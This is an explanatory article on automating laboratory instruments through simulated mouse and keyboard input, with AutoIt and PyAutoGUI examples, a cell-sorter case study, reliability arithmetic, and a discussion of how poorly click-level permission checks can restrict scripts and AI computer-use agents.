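# Simulated mouse and keyboard control of lab instruments by scripts and AI agents, and how far permissions can limit it

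## How a program can operate another through its screen

Simulated input is mouse or keyboard activity that comes from software rather than a person. Laboratories use it to automate instruments whose makers supply a control program for human operators but give other software little or no way to control the instrument. A script, which is a prewritten list of actions and conditions, can press that program's buttons overnight in the order a technician would. Computer-use agents, which are AI systems that look at the screen and choose the next click themselves, also use simulated input.

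Scripts and AI agents normally hold every right of the person whose login they run under. A laboratory may want to grant fewer rights, for example by letting a script start a measurement but not change the calibration. Whether a computer can enforce such a rule depends largely on how much information a click carries from the mouse to the on-screen button, which is very little.

### Instruments, control PCs and missing interfaces

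Most lab instruments consist of two machines. One holds the lasers, pumps, lenses or detectors, and the other is an ordinary PC, usually running Windows. The maker's instrument control software runs on the PC, where it sets the parameters, starts runs and saves the data. Carvalho, in *A Scripting Approach to Automation*, calls computer control a default capability of almost all instruments. The PC may be as old as the instrument. For example, pytemscript, a Python library for running electron microscopes, still supports microscope PCs with Windows XP, which was released in 2001.

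A person operates the control software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and fields on the screen. An application programming interface (API), a documented set of named commands that one program can send to another, works better for a program. With pytemscript, for example, a script requests the voltage of the microscope's electron gun and gets back the number 300.0, whereas a person would have to find the right panel on the screen and read the number there.

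Many instruments have a GUI but no API, partly for commercial reasons. Kusserow (2022), in *The lab of the future is closer than you think!*, a supplier-sponsored article, recalls that vendors often had to write their software from scratch and then limited access to it to recoup their investment. A common standard would help, but it costs both makers and buyers money. Carvalho wrote that the compatibility problem had been recognized since the 1990s and judged that standardization had achieved only limited success against it. The OPC Foundation, which promotes a communication standard for industrial machines, has since set out to create a manufacturer-independent standard for laboratory equipment. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, found self-driving laboratories, where software plans and runs experiments, markedly more interoperable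 than a year earlier, but vendor-neutral access is still the first of the seven areas of work on their two-year roadmap.

Few laboratories write the missing interface themselves. *Owl-AuraID 1.0* (2026), which describes an AI system for operating scientific instruments, gives three reasons: closed-source programs are hard to wrap in new commands, it is sometimes unclear whether doing so is legal, and ordinary laboratories rarely have software engineers to do the work.

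A lab may have to control an instrument through the screen even if it chose its equipment with software control in mind. *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* describes a team that chose its synthesis hardware this way but could not find an instrument for particle size and zeta potential (a measure related to surface charge) that met its needs and gave software full control. The team therefore made its own software imitate key presses and mouse clicks in the manufacturer's program. An optical plate reader in the same lab had only a partial API. Software could check the reader's status and start a measurement, but the wavelengths and other settings were in separate files whose format the manufacturer had not documented.

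### The path of one click

When someone presses the left mouse button on a Windows PC, the mouse driver reports the event to the operating system, which adds it to a queue with events from the keyboard and other devices. Microsoft's *When something gets added to a queue, it takes time* (2014) describes what happens next. A high-priority part of the system takes the event off the queue and runs any low-level hooks, which are routines that other programs have registered to inspect input and, if they choose, reject it. If no hook rejects the event, Windows updates its record of which keys and buttons are down and passes the event toward an application.

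According to Microsoft's *Mouse Input Overview*, Windows typically sends a mouse click as a message to the application window under the cursor's "hot spot", a single pixel. The message gives the type of event (such as left button down), two coordinates measured from the upper-left corner of the window's working area, and the state of the Ctrl and Shift keys and the other mouse buttons. It doesn't describe what is at that point. Some programs make each on-screen button a small window, which receives the message directly. Others draw a whole panel as one surface and use the coordinates to work out which button the user clicked. In both cases, only the program's own code turns the click into a command such as "save" or "start".

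Software can insert input at more than one point in this path. The Windows function SendInput inserts events at the bottom, in the same queue that the hardware drivers feed. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010) describes it as a backdoor into the drivers' mechanism and says the function has no information about what will happen to the input further up.

Windows flags injected keystrokes, and a hook can read that flag, as Raymond Chen (2025) points out in *You can't simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited*. A system setting also controls whether injected input prevents the screen saver from starting. A check could use the flag to distinguish software input from hardware input, but the flag does not identify the program or show whether a person asked for the action. Accessibility aids may also use SendInput, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function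 (winuser.h)*, so blocking all injected input could shut out some disabled users.

A program can also skip the queue and post a message directly to a window, reporting a key press that never took place. Raymond Chen tried this with the text editor Notepad in *Simulating input via WM_CHAR messages may fake out the recipient* (2011). The characters appeared, but the screen saver still started after the one minute it was set to, because the input system had not registered any typing. This method does not work reliably with every program. In a 2025 post, Chen describes a customer whose posted keystrokes worked unreliably because the target program also relied on a keyboard hook, which posted messages do not trigger. This also matters for security, because a hook that screens keyboard input will miss posted messages.

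A script can also use the operating system's accessibility interface to find a button in another program and trigger it without sending a mouse event or moving the cursor. Operating systems provide this interface so that screen readers and similar aids can read and operate other programs' controls. The Windows version is called UI Automation. Chen describes it as one of the two usual ways to drive another program; the other is SendInput, for programs that support UI Automation too poorly.

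### Finding the right button

The simplest script stores the screen coordinates of each click. It moves the cursor to the first point, clicks, waits a few seconds and goes on to the next. This works with any program that can be operated with a mouse, and needs no help from the program's maker. But the screen must look just as it did when the author wrote the script, with the same resolution, the same panel open and nothing on top. If the window has moved, the click hits whatever is now at that point, and a script without further checks continues anyway.

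The self-driving laboratory's team worried that a notification could take the keyboard or mouse focus, causing the routine to send its input to the wrong window. The team ran the measurement program on a dedicated PC, made sure the correct window was maximized and in focus before sending any command, and read pixel values from the screen to confirm that the instrument was ready. The measurements ran reliably, though the team conceded that some of the risk remained.

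Image matching lets a script find an icon even after the window has moved. Wiener, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source FACS automation system for high-throughput cell biology*, used it on a cell sorter that had no API. Their software stores reference pictures of the icons it needs and searches the screen for them; for entries in drop-down menus, it also stores offsets. The search may still fail if an update redraws an icon, the display scaling changes or a dialog box covers the icon, but the script can then detect the failure and stop. Icons that look alike are more dangerous, because the script may find the wrong one and continue.

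Computer-use agents can work without the stored picture. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which a vision model receives a screenshot and a description such as "blue submit button" and returns coordinates for the click. Such an agent can cope with a redesigned icon, but small errors in the coordinates can make it miss the target.

A script can address a control directly instead of relying on pictures or positions. AutoIt's *Introduction*, a manual page for the free Windows scripting tool, lists title, text, class and internal identifier as ways to identify a window. AutoIt can operate buttons, check boxes and text fields directly, even in an inactive window, so a moved window or a stray notification disrupts the script much less. How well this works depends on how the program was built. Standard controls are usually easy to address, but a panel that the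 program draws as one picture may contain nothing a script can address. A new version or a translation can also change the labels that a script relies on.

Timing also causes trouble. In a comment on Chen's 2025 post, a developer, Georg Rottensteiner, reported that with one Microsoft toolkit a click through UI Automation does not return until the button's code has finished. If the button opens a dialog that the script is supposed to fill in, the script is stuck waiting for the click to return. The best workaround Rottensteiner had found was to post a mouse click and hope it worked.

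### Whose rights the click carries

A user session is the period and environment of one login. Programs that a user starts in it normally act with that user's rights, so when a technician's script opens a data file, the operating system checks whether the technician may open it. Operating systems place some limits on simulated input, such as the Windows rule that SendInput may reach only programs at an equal or lower privilege level, but they do little to stop one ordinary program from operating another in the same session.

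A permission is a rule, enforced by software, that determines who may do which action to which object. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* uses "subject" for a user or running program, "operation" for an action such as reading, and "object" for something such as a file. A grid can show the rules, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the allowed operations in the cells.

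*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James Anderson, 1972) set the standard for enforcing such a grid. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel had to assume that someone with a valid login would write hostile programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every request a program makes for data, a device or another program. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

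Anderson's report assessed a commercial system of the time against these conditions. On a Honeywell 635 computer, a hardware check confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system, GCOS III, ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. Nor could GCOS III itself serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

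A filter on the Windows input queue fails the same test, because posted messages and accessibility calls can reach a button without passing through the filter. The panel's basic rule, which limits a program to what its user may do, is also difficult to rely on because it still lets a script use all of the technician's rights.

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the rights its task needs, even if its user has more. The classic source is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A script that starts a measurement and exports the result needs perhaps two or three rights, but in the technician's session it may also be able to delete last month's data. Anderson's definition allowed a finer rule, in which the list of permitted requests depends on the program's function as well as on the user. Applying such a rule requires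 a check that can tell one request from another.

### One click with two meanings

Suppose the control software of an electron microscope draws all its panels on one surface. When the file panel is open, a Save button lies 412 pixels from the left edge and 630 from the top. When the beam panel is open, the switch for the electron beam is in the same place. Windows delivers the same message in both cases, a left click at (412, 630) in that window. A rule at that level can block every click in the window or every click at that point, but either rule also stops the user from saving by mouse. To block only the beam switch, the check would have to determine which panel is open. It could do this by reading the screen, but it would then be prone to the same errors as a script that searches for icons. An accessibility call may include the control's label, which helps, but less so when the label is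 "OK" in a confirmation box.

An API call names the operation. temscript is another Python library for electron microscopes. Its manual, *The COM interface*, lists HTState, the state of the accelerator, and HTValue, a number that a script can read or set. The temscript index has separate entries for BeamBlanked and ColumnValvesOpen. A component between the script and the microscope could let the script read HTState but refuse any attempt to change it, or accept an HTValue only below some ceiling.

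The command that starts the plate reader described above is the same whatever settings the protocol file contains, so a permission check that looked only at the command would allow any wavelength. Blocking an API call works only if the script has no other way to operate the instrument, such as moving the mouse to press the same switch on the screen.

Any arrangement for running an instrument through its screen therefore raises four questions:

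1. Who acts? A person, a script and an agent may all work under one technician's login.
2. What can the check see? It may receive only coordinates, or also the sending program, a control's label or the name of an operation.
3. What can it refuse? The smallest thing it can block may be a single operation, all input to one program or the whole session.
4. What does the record show? An audit trail, a time-stamped record that users cannot alter, may still put the technician's name beside clicks that a script made at three in the morning.

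## AutoIt: joining instruments from different makers with scripted clicks

Matheus Carvalho, of Southern Cross University in Australia, has used AutoIt for more than a decade to make instruments from different manufacturers work together. The tool was already used in office computing. *Automation is a breeze with AutoIt* (2005), for example, describes a computer help desk at Iowa State University that used it for repetitive daily tasks. In *Integration of analytical instruments with computer scripting* (2013), Carvalho applied it to laboratory instruments and claimed that its main advantages were simplicity, because people with minimal programming knowledge could use it, and "universality", meaning that a laboratory could combine instruments from any suppliers. Carvalho's textbook, *Practical Laboratory Automation* (2016), is for technicians and scientists with no background in programming.

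### Who commands the second instrument

In the usual arrangement, the computer controls one instrument, and that instrument controls the others. For instance, when a water analyzer is ready for the next vial, it signals its autosampler, a device that feeds in samples one after another. The user has only one program to operate, which Carvalho's book describes as an advantage. But if the autosampler breaks, the laboratory has to buy the same model again, even if another company sells a cheaper or better one, because the maker designed the analyzer to communicate only with that model.

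The sampler and the analyzer each have their own control program on the PC, and a script operates the programs in turn. It moves the sampler, starts the analyzer, waits, and moves the sampler again. The instruments exchange no signals with each other. A technician who replaces the sampler needs to rewrite only the script lines that operate its program.

The script also has to take over whatever coordination the makers had built into the connection. For example, the needle must be in the vial before the pump starts, or the analyzer may measure air.

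### A script for two fake instruments

Carvalho wrote two small teaching programs so every reader could practice on the same software. FACACO, the "fake carbon analyzer controller", imitates a program that measures dissolved carbon in water. It has Start and Stop buttons, a table of samples, and a large status field whose background changes color. FAKAS, the "fake autosampler", imitates a carousel of ten vials with a needle above it. The user types a position from 1 to 10 and presses "Go to sample", then "Push needle down", and later "Pull needle up".

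FACACO is designed for use without an autosampler. Before each sample, it opens a pop-up warning that the sample must be connected to the pump, and it does not start measuring until someone closes it. A script that joins the two programs must put the needle in the right vial and then close the pop-up.

Suppose a technician has filled in the table, pressed Start and confirmed, and the first warning is on the screen. The simplest script relies on positions and times. The coordinates below are invented, and the text after each semicolon is a comment.

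```
MouseClick("left", 900, 250, 2)  ; FAKAS: double-click the sample field
Send("1")                        ; type position 1
MouseClick("left", 980, 250)     ; press "Go to sample"
Sleep(5000)                      ; wait 5 seconds
MouseClick("left", 980, 300)     ; press "Push needle down"
Sleep(3000)
MouseClick("left", 480, 420)     ; FACACO: press OK in the pop-up
Sleep(60000)                     ; allow a minute for sampling
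MouseClick("left", 980, 350)     ; press "Pull needle up"
```

After a further pause for the measurement to finish, the script repeats these lines with position 2, and so on.

This version runs every step on a fixed schedule, whatever the screen shows. If the pop-up for sample 1 opens late, the click at (480, 420) misses it and FACACO keeps waiting. The script still raises the needle, moves to vial 2 and clicks again. The second click closes the pop-up, so FACACO measures the water in vial 2 and enters the result beside the name of sample 1. Every later result may then be one row out. Longer pauses make this error less likely but slow the whole run.

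A better script waits for signs on the screen. AutoIt's WinWait command pauses until a window with a given title appears, so the technician no longer has to guess when the pop-up will open. It should have a time limit. FredShack's *Automating tasks with AutoIt*, a personal page of code examples, has a function that stops the script with an error message if the expected window never appears. To find out when sampling has ended, the script can check the color of one pixel in FACACO's status field:

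```
If WinWait("Warning", "", 120) = 0 Then Exit  ; no pop-up in 2 minutes
MouseClick("left", 480, 420)                  ; press OK
Do
    Sleep(500)
    $color = PixelGetColor(300, 520)          ; status field
    If $color = $red Then Exit                ; someone pressed Stop
Until $color = $measuring                     ; sampling is over
```

Here `$red` and `$measuring` stand for colors the technician has noted beforehand. The script checks for red because FACACO turns the field red when someone presses Stop. A loop that waited only for `$measuring` would then never end, and the needle would stay in the vial.

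Waiting removes the timing failures, but the script still works only if the right pixels are in the right places. If another window covers the status field, the script reads that window's color instead. A colleague who moves the mouse at the wrong moment can also make a click land in the wrong place. The textbook has a section on blocking the keyboard and mouse while a script runs, which means the script restricts the person rather than the other way around.

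The third version addresses the fields and buttons directly:

```
ControlSetText("FAKAS", "", "Edit1", "1")
ControlClick("FAKAS", "", "[TEXT:Go to sample]")
$status = ControlGetText("FAKAS", "", "Static2")
```

A covered window or a nudged mouse no longer disrupts the script, so the technician can use the PC for something else while it runs. The script can also read a status as text instead of inferring it from a color.

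The script still depends on AutoIt's names for controls, such as "Edit1" for the first text field in a window and "Static2" for the second label, and a new software version may change the numbering. Programs made with LabVIEW, a graphical programming system popular in laboratories, have nonstandard controls, and Carvalho's book has an appendix on operating them through UI Automation. Another appendix covers text recognition on screen images, which Carvalho considered sometimes useful but still imperfect.

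None of the three versions handles the pop-up properly. The warning is meant to make a person check that the sample is connected, but the script presses OK every time, even if the vial is empty or the needle has bent. Confirmation boxes like this one don't work as a safeguard when a script dismisses them without checking anything.

### Setups that ran real samples

In *A low cost, easy to build, portable, and universal autosampler for liquids*, Carvalho and Eyre (2013) connected a robotic arm kit to three analytical instruments and used it for eight kinds of water measurement, including pH, alkalinity and total nitrogen. In one case from Carvalho's book, an automated titrator used an arm that cost less than US$500 instead of the autosampler designed for it, which would have cost more than US$50,000.

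Those prices do not include labor. The arm moves in arcs, so someone had to work out its positions with advanced geometry or by trial and error. Carvalho found computer-controlled routers much easier to program because they move in straight lines. When an analyzer's own sampler needed several days of repairs, the laboratory replaced it with a router and finished the measurements on time.

Other setups cost almost nothing. The laboratory had a water analyzer designed only for manual operation, and a broken analyzer from another manufacturer whose autosampler still worked. Staff connected the working analyzer's sampling line to the old autosampler, synchronized the two with AutoIt, and measured hundreds of samples. Another script ran a carbon analyzer that sampled water from a reservoir every 15 minutes, so the team could follow an algal bloom without anyone staying overnight.

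The laboratory used AutoIt's simulated clicks to control some chromatography accessories, even though the software for its main analyzers had its own scripting language that could have done this. The staff already knew AutoIt, and someone would have had to learn the other language. A maker who carefully limits an official command interface therefore cannot assume that customers will use that interface.

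The best-documented setup is an autosampler for solids, described in *Open-source autosampler for elemental and isotopic analyses of solids* (Carvalho, Eickhoff and Drexl, 2020). It feeds samples to an elemental analyzer, which burns materials such as soil to measure their carbon and nitrogen. The parts cost about AU$540 plus extras, compared with AU$10,000 and AU$20,000 for two commercial models. The analyzer's control program, Isodat, shows a message in its status bar when it starts a measurement. This message triggers the AutoIt script to operate a carousel and three valves through a separate terminal program. The sample drops into a chamber between two valves, helium flushes out the air for a minute, and the sample falls through the remaining valves into the furnace.

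By the time the team wrote the article, the sampler had run almost daily for more than a year and had delivered over 6,000 samples. Precision stayed within the instrument's specification, at 1% for both carbon and nitrogen. One load of 95 samples ran for almost 24 hours without an operator.

The valve motors drew so much current that they disturbed communication between the PC and the control board, so the script closed and reopened the connection after at most three commands. The repeated reconnecting made the terminal program crash. To prevent this, the script shut the program down and restarted it once every sample run.

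The script needs to read only one line of status text from Isodat to time the sampler, but when it runs in a technician's session, it could press any button in the program.

### Other laboratories and other tools

Rupp, Peschke and colleagues (2022) tested the approach on a wider range of work in *Establishment of low-cost laboratory automation processes using AutoIt and 4-axis robots*. They used a low-cost robot arm for pipetting, feeding samples to an atomic absorption spectrometer (which measures chemical elements, mostly metals), and inoculating bacterial cultures. An ordinary webcam read barcodes. A trained professional also did all the experiments by hand, and the team found no significant difference in accuracy or precision between the manual and automated work. They listed lack of speed among the system's limitations.

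AutoHotkey, a free, open-source scripting language for Windows, is closely related to AutoIt. Tentarelli, Romero and Lamb (2022), in *Script-based automation of analytical instrument software tasks*, used it in laboratories with several identical instruments, where analysts repeat the same steps in the control software all day. Their scripts monitor the systems, help prepare worklists and reduce downtime. The scripts leave the vendor's software unmodified, so they work with several vendors' packages and several versions of Windows. An analyst can start a script from a desktop icon, or Windows Task Scheduler can start it automatically. A scheduled script may run under an analyst's login while that analyst is away.

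*An expandable voice user interface as lab assistant* (Avila Vazquez, Rupp and colleagues, 2023) describes Rainbow, an assistant that runs scripted clicks in response to spoken commands. It is for people who are wearing gloves and do not want to touch a keyboard. AutoIt operates the Google Translate web page, which turns the user's speech into text. AutoIt then copies the text, looks for a matching command and carries it out. A separate script operates SoftMax Pro, the control software for a plate reader. Users can tell Rainbow to connect the reader, open or save a protocol, open the lid and start a measurement.

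Thirty-eight volunteers wearing masks tested Rainbow in a laboratory with the ventilation running. Rainbow carried out 91.3% of 1,349 spoken commands correctly, whereas Google Translate alone recognized 85.1%. Much of the improvement came from a list of common mishearings, such as "safe" for "save". After one employee spent four minutes adding 12 personal mishearings, Rainbow's accuracy for that employee rose from 95.8% to 98.6%. These results mainly concern speech recognition, since the volunteers read prepared commands aloud and the team left testing in routine laboratory work for later.

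Rainbow gives its user a fixed menu of spoken commands. The menu limits what someone can ask for by voice, somewhat as a permission list would, but the AutoIt scripts behind it, and any other script on the same PC, can still use the rest of SoftMax Pro.

*AutonoMS* (2024) describes a more elaborate layer of this kind, for a mass spectrometer and a sampler whose Agilent control programs run on two separate PCs. Its code uses pywinauto, a Python library for operating Windows programs, to provide functions for tasks such as loading a method, starting or stopping a run and checking the vacuum pump pressure. One PC can call the sampler functions on the other over the network. Other software can request an operation by name, as with an API, but the layer still works through these control programs.

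### Scripting against a common standard

Carvalho's book presents scripting as a rival to communication standards and calls it "the only one with real odds of solving this problem". Its main example of a standard is SiLA (Standardization in Lab Automation), developed by a consortium that includes instrument makers, software suppliers and pharmaceutical companies.

The book favors scripting partly because it already works and requires no changes from instrument makers, whereas a standard succeeds only if the industry adopts it. Makers have little reason to spend money on a standard that may never spread. Free tools such as AutoIt are enough for scripting, while the "integrator" program that controls standardized instruments may cost money. Carvalho also argues that standards exclude too much. They make working instruments that do not comply obsolete, leave out new inexpensive devices that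 were not designed for laboratories, and delay better technical solutions until someone revises the standard. The last chapter advises makers to stop developing laboratory standards and give every instrument a GUI with accessible controls.

Some of this is now out of date. In SiLA 2, the current version, each instrument has a server, a program that receives requests and describes the commands it accepts, with their units and limits. UniteLabs' *End Times Are Nigh for the ‘Fragmentation Tax’* (2026) explains that the requesting software can read this description and catch a malformed command before sending it. A new kind of device can describe new commands in the same way, so the standard holds back new designs less than Carvalho feared. Cost is also less of an obstacle, since developers can get open-source SiLA code in four programming languages, according to SLAS, a professional society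 for laboratory automation. Out of 5, SLAS rates the standard 5 for activity, 4 for both adoption and maturity, and 3 for vendor support.

Instrument makers are adopting the open standard SiLA 2, at least for some products. INTEGRA, for example, has added SiLA 2 commands to a reagent dispenser. The OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA* describes LADS, another open laboratory standard.

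Large customers are also pressing the makers to support open connectivity. UniteLabs reported in July 2026 that automation leads at Roche, Bayer, Takeda, Novo Nordisk and other organizations had signed a letter of intent to require it in all new hardware purchases, with 2027 as the target. If they follow through, makers will have a commercial reason to adopt standards, which Carvalho thought they lacked. UniteLabs stands to benefit, because it sells connections between instruments and helps maintain SiLA 2, and a letter of intent does not guarantee that laboratories will get compliant machines. The requirement would also cover only new purchases, so Carvalho's 2016 argument still applies to a ten-year-old analyzer with a working GUI and no API.

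Carvalho compares scripting and standards mainly on cost, effort and availability. For permissions, a SiLA 2 command has the same advantage over a click as any other API call, and the units and limits in its description would help determine which values a permission check should refuse.

### Does it work with any instrument?

Carvalho and Eyre's claim that the method is universal came with the condition that both devices have a GUI. LIMSWiki's *Laboratory automation*, an article in an online encyclopedia for laboratory software, repeats the claim without that condition, saying the method can integrate "any machine regardless of their brand". Judging by the variety of equipment in these studies, brand does seem to matter little, but several other factors matter a good deal.

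Scripted clicks can control an instrument only if it has a program with a visible window on a computer that the script can reach. Many devices have only buttons and a small display. Vision Systems Design's *Affordable Vision-Enabled Robotic System Enhances Automation for Bioanalytical Labs* describes reading such devices with a camera on a robot arm and software that recognizes the digits. To change the settings as well, a laboratory would need a robot to press the buttons.

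Someone must also be logged in. A locked Windows screen stops simulated mouse clicks from reaching the control software, though commands sent directly to a button or other on-screen control may still work. A laboratory that runs a click-based script overnight therefore has to leave the PC unlocked, and anyone who walks past can use it with the technician's permissions.

The layout, or at least the names of the controls, must stay the same, and the screen must show the information the script relies on. The sampler for solids could start at the right moment because Isodat displayed a message, but Isodat had no similar signal for many mechanical faults. An oversized sample could jam a valve, and a loose screw could let in air, which showed up as a gradual rise in background nitrogen from one sample to the next. A technician checking the results may notice such a trend, but a script waiting for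 a status message will keep feeding in samples.

People still have to prepare and load the samples, and some materials cannot be handled automatically. Carvalho (2023), in *Automated weighing in the stable isotope lab*, found that the powders in such a laboratory varied too much for an automatic weighing device. A simplified device that handled only the weighing capsules still saved 64% of the operator's time at the balance.

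Some antivirus programs treated FACACO and FAKAS as infected because Carvalho had written them in AutoIt, and a laboratory's IT department may not allow AutoIt at all.

A technician who can log in to the PC and run AutoIt there can automate the instrument without the maker's cooperation or even knowledge, because the script uses the control software as it is. The PC's administrators are best placed to prevent this.

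## A cell sorter run by a script that reads the screen

Most of the AutoIt setups repeated the same steps for every sample. Cell sorting is harder to script because each sample needs its own settings, which an operator normally chooses by studying a plot of the data. Wiener and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, automated this work on a Sony SH800S cell sorter, which has no API.

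A cell sorter sends cells in single file past lasers while detectors measure each cell's size and fluorescence. It then encloses each cell in a droplet, charges the droplets that hold wanted cells, and uses an electric field to steer them into a separate container.

The Biohub team was mapping where proteins sit in human cells. It used gene editing to attach a fluorescent tag to a different protein in each sample, then isolated the brightest 1% of cells. Some proteins are much more abundant than others, so a cell that is bright in one sample would be dim in another. So for each sample, operators draw a new "gate", a region on the plot that encloses the cells to keep.

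### One sample from tube to plate

The user puts up to 18 tubes in a holder that both keeps them near 4 °C and shakes them so the cells stay in suspension. A worklist file lists each sample's name, its place in the holder and the well where its sorted cells should go. A robot arm carries the first tube to the sorter, and a Python script controls the PC's mouse and keyboard through PyAutoGUI, an open-source library.

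To name the sample, the script looks for a blue tube icon and clicks the text beside it. A simplified version might look like this, with invented file names and distances:

```
box = pyautogui.locateOnScreen("blue_tube.png", confidence=0.9)
x, y = pyautogui.center(box)
pyautogui.doubleClick(x + 60, y)   # the name is right of the icon
pyautogui.write("plate3_B07")
```

According to the PyAutoGUI manual page *Screenshot Functions*, the search starts at the top left of the screen and returns the first match, so the script would click a second copy of the icon if one appeared higher up. The confidence setting lets the search tolerate small pixel differences. Searching in grayscale is about 30% faster but can produce false matches. If nothing matches, current versions raise an error, which stops the script unless it includes code to handle the error.

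The sorter next measures some of the cells without sorting them. The script reads the number of cells per second from the screen, estimates the sample's concentration, and adjusts the pressure that will push the sample through the machine. It then exports the raw data to a file through the sorter's menus.

A separate routine reads the file and computes the gate from contour lines it draws on the plot. The 80% contour sets the gate's height and the 25% contour shapes its sides. The routine then shifts and rotates the shape until it contains 1% of the cells, which gives a polygon with up to 60 corners.

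The script transfers these corners to the control software with GateVertexTool.exe, a small command-line program supplied by Sony, whose staff co-wrote the paper. Nonprofit laboratories can request the program from Sony. The team noted that PyAutoGUI could draw the polygon with the mouse instead. But the tool receives the coordinates as numbers, as an API call would, so a check could refuse a gate that covered half the plot. The script's other instructions to the sorter are ordinary clicks and keystrokes.

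Finally, the script starts the sort, and the sorter delivers 1,200 cells into one well of a plate. Each sample takes about 60 interactions with the GUI and an average of 328 seconds. Measuring and sorting account for three quarters of that time, which leaves about 82 seconds for the robot arm, the gate calculation and the clicking. A full-screen image search takes one or two seconds, so 60 searches could take up all 82 seconds. The script can save time by reusing screen positions it has stored.

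### Pop-ups and stop keys

The sorter's software opens a pop-up window when it detects a problem such as an empty tube or a low level of sheath fluid, the liquid that carries the cells. The Biohub program runs a second routine alongside the main one to watch for these windows. When one appears, the program alerts the user on Slack, a chat service, with a screenshot. The user must clear the fault before restarting the run. The AutoIt script for Carvalho's fake analyzer instead pressed OK at every warning. The difference comes from how the Biohub team wrote its program, since a script that can click the sorter's other buttons could presumably dismiss its warnings too.

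The script's clicks can also fail when the GUI refreshes slowly, an icon is missing or a stored position is out of date. The user can then do the missed step by hand and let the script continue. Most runs can resume after an error, though the user sometimes has to sort a sample again. Wiener and colleagues considered error handling a limitation of working without an API, which would report faults directly and let software deal with some of them.

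Three hotkeys let a person at the PC pause, resume or stop the run. PyAutoGUI also has an emergency stop, which raises an error if the cursor is in a corner of the main screen when the script calls one of the library's functions. A tenth-of-a-second delay after each call gives the user time to push the mouse there. One line in a script can disable this feature, though the library's developer strongly advises against it. Both kinds of stop act on the script, so stopping the script after it has started a sort does not by itself stop the sorter.

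### Sorting the same samples by hand

An expert user sorted the same 12 samples manually and with the automated system. The manual run took 70 minutes and the automated run 66. But the user had to attend to the sorter throughout the manual run, while the automated run needed less than five minutes of setup, a 93% reduction in hands-on work. The team found that one person could sort 96 samples in a day with the system, a job that had taken four people two days manually.

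The automatic gates enclosed nearly the same cells as an expert's hand-drawn gates, although the comparison covered only 12 samples. The algorithm also draws the same gate every time from the same data, while people's gates vary between operators and from day to day. The match with the expert is better evidence that the gates are correct than this consistency is, because a bad rule would also produce the same gate every time.

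The team had built two copies of the system, each with about $15,000 of added equipment. By the time of publication, the two had sorted more than 1,000 samples and, by the team's estimate, saved over 376 hours of hands-on work. In the comparison, the system saved 65 minutes per dozen samples, which comes to only about 90 hours for 1,000 samples, so the estimate probably also includes the time of the extra people that manual sorting required.

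Some laboratories automate less and keep a person at the instrument. In *Semi-automated image acquisition and analyses for broad users utilizing macro keyboards* (2025), Watanabe and Taniguchi programmed each key of a small keyboard to carry out several microscope actions, such as changing the lens and moving to an approximate focus. The manual work had included 10 to 20 mouse clicks per sample. Five to ten keys replaced most of that work and cut the time by 50–75%. The user starts each group of actions and can look at the screen before starting the next.

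### How reliable each click must be

The Biohub user can leave a batch alone only if every interaction works or the script can recover without help. Twelve samples with 60 interactions each make 720 interactions. The following arithmetic is an illustration, not a measurement of the Biohub system. Suppose every interaction has the same probability of failure, *p*, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that the whole batch runs without a failure is then

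(1 − *p*)^720

For a 95% chance of a clean batch, *p* must be about 0.00007, or 7 failures in 100,000 interactions. A day's work of 96 samples takes 5,760 interactions, so it is less likely to run cleanly at the same failure rate.

| Failures per interaction | Chance of a clean batch (12 samples) | Chance of a clean day (96 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 0.3% |
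| 1 in 10,000 | 93% | 56% |
| 7 in 100,000 | 95% | 67% |

A script that gets 999 of every 1,000 interactions right would therefore fail at least once in about half of all batches. Wiener and colleagues described GUI control errors as rare but did not report an error rate to compare with these figures.

Reducing the number of clicks makes a clean batch more likely. If the script had to click 60 gate corners for each sample, it would make about 1,440 interactions per batch, and with 7 failures per 100,000 the chance of a clean batch would fall from 95% to 90%. Sony's tool avoids those clicks. *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* describes a similar choice for a plate reader. The team studied example protocol files and wrote code to generate new ones instead of clicking the settings into the maker's program. They considered this more robust than simulated input, though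 a software update could still change the file format.

Real failures often come in groups. If an update redraws an icon that the script must find for every sample, the script will fail each time until someone replaces the stored picture. On a slow PC, several clicks in a row may come too early. At the same average failure rate, grouping leaves more batches without failures than the table shows, but the bad batches have several failures each.

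The calculation also gives all failures the same weight. A missing icon pauses the run and may delay the user by a few minutes, but a click on the wrong icon could label one sample's cells with another sample's name without triggering any message.

### Choosing settings from a list

The Biohub script calculates the gate and pressure by fixed rules. A decade earlier, software was already making more open-ended choices through a GUI. *MUSCLE* (Bradbury, Genta-Jouve and colleagues, 2014) described a program that tried different settings on a mass spectrometer and used the results to choose the next ones.

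The instrument combined a liquid chromatograph, which separates the chemicals in a sample, with a mass spectrometer, which identifies and measures them as they emerge. Both have many settings, and changing one can alter the best value of another. Earlier automatic optimizers for such instruments each worked with one manufacturer's equipment and would have needed extensive reprogramming to work with another's.

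Users can adapt MUSCLE to a new instrument without writing code. They create a "visual script" for each setting with Sikuli, a library that finds controls by their appearance, much as PyAutoGUI does. They then list the settings that MUSCLE may change and give each a minimum, a maximum and a step size. For example, a column temperature between 30 and 60 °C in steps of 5 °C would have seven permitted values.

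A genetic algorithm picks a value for every setting on the list, and the visual scripts enter the values and start an analysis. MUSCLE scores the result for speed, number of target chemicals detected and signal strength. The algorithm then picks the next values by combining and randomly altering the best-scoring sets of values found so far. The user sets the maximum number of runs, can follow the results as they arrive, and can pause or stop the process.

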